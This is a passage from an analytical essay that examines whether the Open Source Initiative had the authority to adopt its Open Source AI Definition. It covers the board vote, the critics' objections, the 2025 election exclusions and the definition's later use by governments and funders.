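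According to Cassel, Sam Johnston complained that only the OSI's board, not its membership, had approved the AI definition. That is true, but the bylaws gave members no say. The OSI itself encouraged the belief that they had one. In November 2024 its new chair, Tracy Hinds, defended the AI project to Richard Gall (*The Open Source AI Definition*, 2024) by saying that the OSI followed the priorities of its "community-elected board".

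The bylaws are less clear about whether the OSI's purposes cover AI. Of the eight purposes they list, seven concern open source software and its licences, and the last is to "advocate for open source principles". The OSI may act outside these purposes only to an insubstantial degree. An AI definition fits the last purpose if it is read fairly generously, and AI systems contain software, so the board probably acted within its powers. But the bylaws bind only the OSI, so outside developers have no duty to accept what its board adopts.

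### Custom

Most of the OSI's influence comes from habit. Developers, lawyers and regulators have used its list of approved licences for over two decades because it saves them from judging every licence themselves. At a public session in Raleigh, an official from the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the board that the OSD helped him argue for open source software in government. Riehle praised this kind of influence as a "cultural achievement".

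People rely on the OSI for software licences, but that is weak evidence that they accept its judgement on training data. The OSI conceded the difference in its launch speech, published as *Text of the keynote at All Things Open*: "OSI traditionally hasn't dealt with data, we deal with software". It said it had to define the term anyway because regulators were already using it, "lest someone else would do it for us".

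In the OSI's favour, the Open Source Definition had no customary authority when it was published either, and gained it because people found it useful. Because of the OSI's reputation, people considered its AI definition when they would have ignored one from an unknown group. Whether the AI definition becomes a standard depends on how many people use it.

### The vote on 27 October 2024

Nine directors met in Raleigh for the board's first in-person meeting since the pandemic, with Maffulli as a guest. Catharina Maracke and Josh Berkus were absent. According to the minutes (Open Source Initiative, 2024), the board reached a quorum at 5:32 a.m. Pacific time and adjourned 65 minutes later.

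The resolution lists four deliverables that the drafting process had presented to the board:

- the text of the definition;
- support from AI developers, deployers, researchers, users and subjects;
- objections and disagreement among the participants;
- a report on the process.

Carlo Piana, the outgoing chair, moved the resolution and Hinds seconded it. The minutes then read "All others approve". The vote was almost certainly unanimous, since the board names dissenters, as it did with Berkus in January 2026. Colannino, the Microsoft employee who had also sat in the Pythia working group, voted, and the minutes mention no recusal. The bylaws refer to stricter conflict-of-interest rules for contracts and transactions, not for documents like the definition.

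The minutes record no discussion of the objections. The directors had received them as a deliverable and may well have debated them at length before the meeting. But the board did not answer them in its resolution or explain why it found them insufficient, so an outsider cannot tell which ones the directors took seriously. Rough consensus, the method Johnston prefers, would have required the board to address them.

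The resolution also relies on the volunteers' tests. It states that community members had examined whether qualifying systems gave people the four freedoms, but the volunteers had checked which systems came with the required components. That is easier to establish, and it does not show whether someone can study a model properly without its data.

### The board's defence

On 29 October six directors took questions for 45 minutes before about 30 people. Joyce, who had led the co-design, moderated. Brockmeier asked how the OSI would regain the trust of people who thought it had chased a "shiny ball nobody asked it to chase".

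Hinds replied that people had demanded a definition and wanted it "yesterday". Sayeed Choudhury pointed to pending regulation that used the term without defining it, and asked who was better placed than the OSI to define it. Other candidates included the Linux Foundation, which had introduced its Model Openness Framework for grading models by how much their developers release in April 2024, and the Free Software Foundation, which had been working on its own criteria since May. Choudhury's question was still fair, because neither had the OSI's record with regulators on the term "open source".

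Thierry Carrez said that the board had started without a strong position and that he was "very sympathetic" to the dissenters. He saw the goal as repeating the success of open source software in AI, and thought some critics were just trying to translate the OSD. He also said that rebuilding models was not a practical goal if only a handful of companies and governments could afford it. A reader replied below Brockmeier's article that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware. The cost of rebuilding also doesn't stop someone who only wants to search the training data for a faulty or stolen source.

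The directors presented version 1.0 as provisional. Pamela Chestek expected the implementation to change but not the principles, and Choudhury called it "a stable definition, but it's not permanent". Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK and a former OSI director, told Gall that this made it unhelpful for legislation, because lawmakers see a changing definition as a risk. The launch speech had noted that the OSD was still changing five years after publication. The comparison is fair, but the OSI had justified its hurry by citing the needs of regulators, who want a text that doesn't change.

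### Did the OSI know enough about AI?

Johnston published an essay on 15 October 2024 arguing that the OSI lacked the competence to define open source AI. He later noted that none of the directors claimed AI expertise in their profiles. Giacomo Tesio discussed the essay in a mailing-list message, *The OSI lacks competence to define Open Source AI*, and passed on a forum post that he said the OSI had censored. The post's author argued that "OSAID cannot be defined by people who could not build AI", and that asking Google, Meta and Microsoft for help was like asking Microsoft in 1998 how to define open source.

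The OSI, which never claimed to have started as an expert, answered the charge of ignorance by saying that it had gone "on a quest to learn" from machine learning specialists, lawyers and others. It also said that EleutherAI and LLM360, two groups that build models openly, agreed with the boundary it had set. This is a good answer, because standards bodies often rely on outside experts, and half of the Pythia working group came from the organisation that built Pythia.

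Technical knowledge would not have settled the main dispute anyway. An engineer can say which materials help with a particular change to a model, but how much a developer must release to deserve the name "open source" is a question of values. Zacchiroli, a computer scientist, had called the OSI's decision political for that reason.

The OSI's descriptions of its own rule are more worrying because they don't match the text. The OSI said in its launch speech that open source AI gives people "all of the data that you can legally share". Three weeks later, Hinds told Gall that the preferred form for modification includes "the data itself, unless it's illegal to distribute". Version 1.0 doesn't require developers to release all the data they legally can. Either the OSI's leaders misdescribed the text or the text fails to state what they meant, and either mistake weakens the OSI's claim to be the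 authority on the term.

### Approval as part of the definition

Version 1.0 requires code to be available under "OSI-approved licenses", and data information and parameters under "OSI-approved terms". Mitchell, in *Open Source When We Say So*, objected that this makes the OSI's approval part of the definition. The OSD never mentions the OSI. For years the OSI also refused to approve some licences because they duplicated popular ones, even though it thought they met the OSD. Software under those licences was still open source but not OSI-approved.

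The AI definition removes that distinction. If a developer released all of a neural network's code, data and parameters under a new licence that let anyone do anything with them, the release would fail the definition until the OSI approved the licence. Mitchell admitted that he had not followed the drafting and that the wording could have been an accident.

He reads the text correctly. The rule rarely matters while developers use familiar licences such as Apache 2.0, but new licences appear. In January 2026 the OSI's licence committee was still discussing the ModelGo licences, which the OSI's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026) links to the AI definition. A developer who had released code under one of them would have had to wait for the board's decision.

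Approval is useful because a fixed list spares users from reading every licence and filters out badly drafted ones. In February 2026, for example, the board rejected a licence because its ambiguities made it impossible to tell whether it met the OSD. But the OSI could have kept its list and still written "terms that meet the Open Source Definition". The wording is also confusing for parameters, which the document elsewhere says may be "free by their nature", in which case there may be no terms to approve.

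### Would the existing definition have been enough?

Perens thinks the OSI should never have written a second definition. He told Cassel that the OSD can be applied to AI as it stands, and that the OSI should have published a procedure for applying it. He would apply it to both the software and the training data, which he regards as source code. He also feared that a separate definition for AI would set a precedent. Somebody would next write a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the inconvenient rights, he thought, and eventually each company might have its own definition.

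Perens is clearly right about licences that restrict use. Chestek herself said in Raleigh that a system with a commercial limitation is "just not open source", and that nobody needs to examine its data information to see this. Gaël Blondelle argued at the same session that the OSI had to define open source AI or lose ground on the OSD, but the OSD already ruled out the licences that the OSI complained about most.

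Perens assumes that the data is source, so his approach doesn't avoid the dispute over data. The OSI would still have had to decide what the preferred form for modification is for a model, and it would have needed the same authority to do so.

Brock also opposed the new definition, but for almost the opposite reason. She said lawyers had warned for decades against treating data and software alike, because different rights apply to them. She wanted separate definitions for the components, where definitions were needed at all. So critics who agreed that the OSI should have left the OSD alone disagreed about what the OSD required of an AI model.

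### What the endorsements are worth

The Open Source Initiative lists supporters from SUSE, Mozilla, Bloomberg, Intel, EleutherAI, Nextcloud and many universities. Officials also signed, including Audrey Tang for Taiwan's government and Bastien Guerry for code.gouv.fr, the French state's open source office. EleutherAI's support matters especially because it builds and publishes models.

Some of the others supported the OSI's work without fully endorsing the text. Bloomberg supported its "initial efforts to begin establishing a clearer definition". The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed body that certifies open technology, welcomed the OSI's "stewardship" of the process but planned to keep requiring open training data in its own standard. Germany's Open Source Business Alliance supported the approach but said fully open data would be an even better foundation. The list is evidence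 of plenty of goodwill toward the OSI, but not that its supporters agreed with the compromise on data.

### The 2025 board election

Bradley Kuhn ran for the OSI board to get the definition repealed. He shared a platform with Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI director, and they also wanted to change the agreement that requires directors to "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". According to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, Fontana called this requirement a self-imposed gag order. A director elected to repeal the definition could argue for repeal only within the board and would have to support the definition publicly.

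In *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025), Kuhn recounts that after voting closed, but before telling candidates the results, the OSI gave them 47 hours to sign its board agreement. He wrote that candidates had learned at their orientation that they need not sign so early. Maffulli explained that the OSI had heard during the voting that some candidates did not intend to sign.

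The OSI then excluded three candidates from the count. Two had not signed the current agreement and one had returned it late, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025). The announcement did not name them, but a petition quoted by the news site FOSS Force (2025) identified them as Kuhn, Fontana and Bentley Hensel. Piana kept his seat, and Ruth Suehle and McCoy Smith joined the board. Affiliates cast 47 valid ballots and individuals cast 148.

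The board had the legal right to exclude the candidates, since it appoints the directors. It could instead have counted and published the votes, then declined to seat anyone who would not sign. Because it excluded the candidates first, nobody outside the OSI knows how much support repeal had among the organization's most engaged supporters. Two new directors could not have repealed the definition against the rest of the board anyway. In a review that April, the board acknowledged that the election and the AI definition both showed that supporters needed better ways to give feedback.

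### A new director and a next version

In September 2025 FOSS Force asked Brock and Perens whether they had changed their minds, and neither had. Perens said that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI as an authority, citing Meta, and that openwashing was still the main problem described in the OSI's own anniversary report. Brock complained that a report sponsored by Meta contained invented definitions of open source AI and open source software, and blamed the OSI for starting the trend. This is hard to believe, because companies were already using the term in their own ways before the OSI began defining it. Perens also raised the new problem that if an AI remembers conversations, its users become contributors whose private chats are part of the source. This is at least as much a problem for his own view that data is source code.

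Maffulli left in October 2025, and Deborah Bryant became interim director. In January 2026 she asked the board to cancel that spring's election. Only one of the three employees who used to run elections remained, and Bryant thought the elections had not achieved their purpose. The board agreed, with Berkus opposed. Her announcement, the Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026), called the old system "performatively democratic" and easy to manipulate, and stated that the OSI "is not structured as a membership organization". That statement was consistent with the bylaws but undercut Hinds's earlier appeal to a community-elected board.

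The board set up a working group to find a better way of choosing directors. According to the Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026), the group's six initial members were all directors, and four of them had voted for the AI definition. The board also extended the terms of two directors to October 2026. In December the Open Source Initiative gave an update from the group in *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026) and promised governance that fits both the bylaws and "the needs of the ecosystem".

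Duane O'Brien, who had run open source programmes at Indeed and Capital One, became executive director of the Open Source Initiative in April 2026. The organisation had advertised that the job would include building consensus around "the next version" of the AI definition, and it began holding public meetings on the subject that autumn. In the press release from the Open Source Initiative (2026), O'Brien mentioned AI but not the definition.

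### Use by governments and funders

The OSI has promoted its definition of open source AI to governments with limited success. In September 2025, its staff told the board about a letter in which members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to call out companies that restrict the use of supposedly open source AI. The Open Source Definition (OSD) would have supported that complaint just as well. The Commission applies its own test for the AI Act's exemption, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance has adopted a stricter standard that requires all the data.

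In *Europe and Open Source AI*, a policy paper published in July, Mitchell Baker (2026) urged the EU to go further and require any project that calls itself open source AI to meet version 1.0 of the definition before it receives public funding. Baker co-founded Mozilla, which endorsed the definition. Under her proposal, projects that released more, as measured by the Linux Foundation's framework or the Alliance's standard, would get more money and computing time.

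She expects the meaning of open source AI to remain unsettled for some time, until developers and policymakers have enough practical experience, and her argument doesn't depend on the OSI having settled it. She chose the OSI's definition because it is already widely understood, and she answers critics who find it too weak by using it only as a minimum. Under her proposal, a company that withheld its training code could not get EU funding for open source AI, even if its model qualified for the AI Act's exemption.
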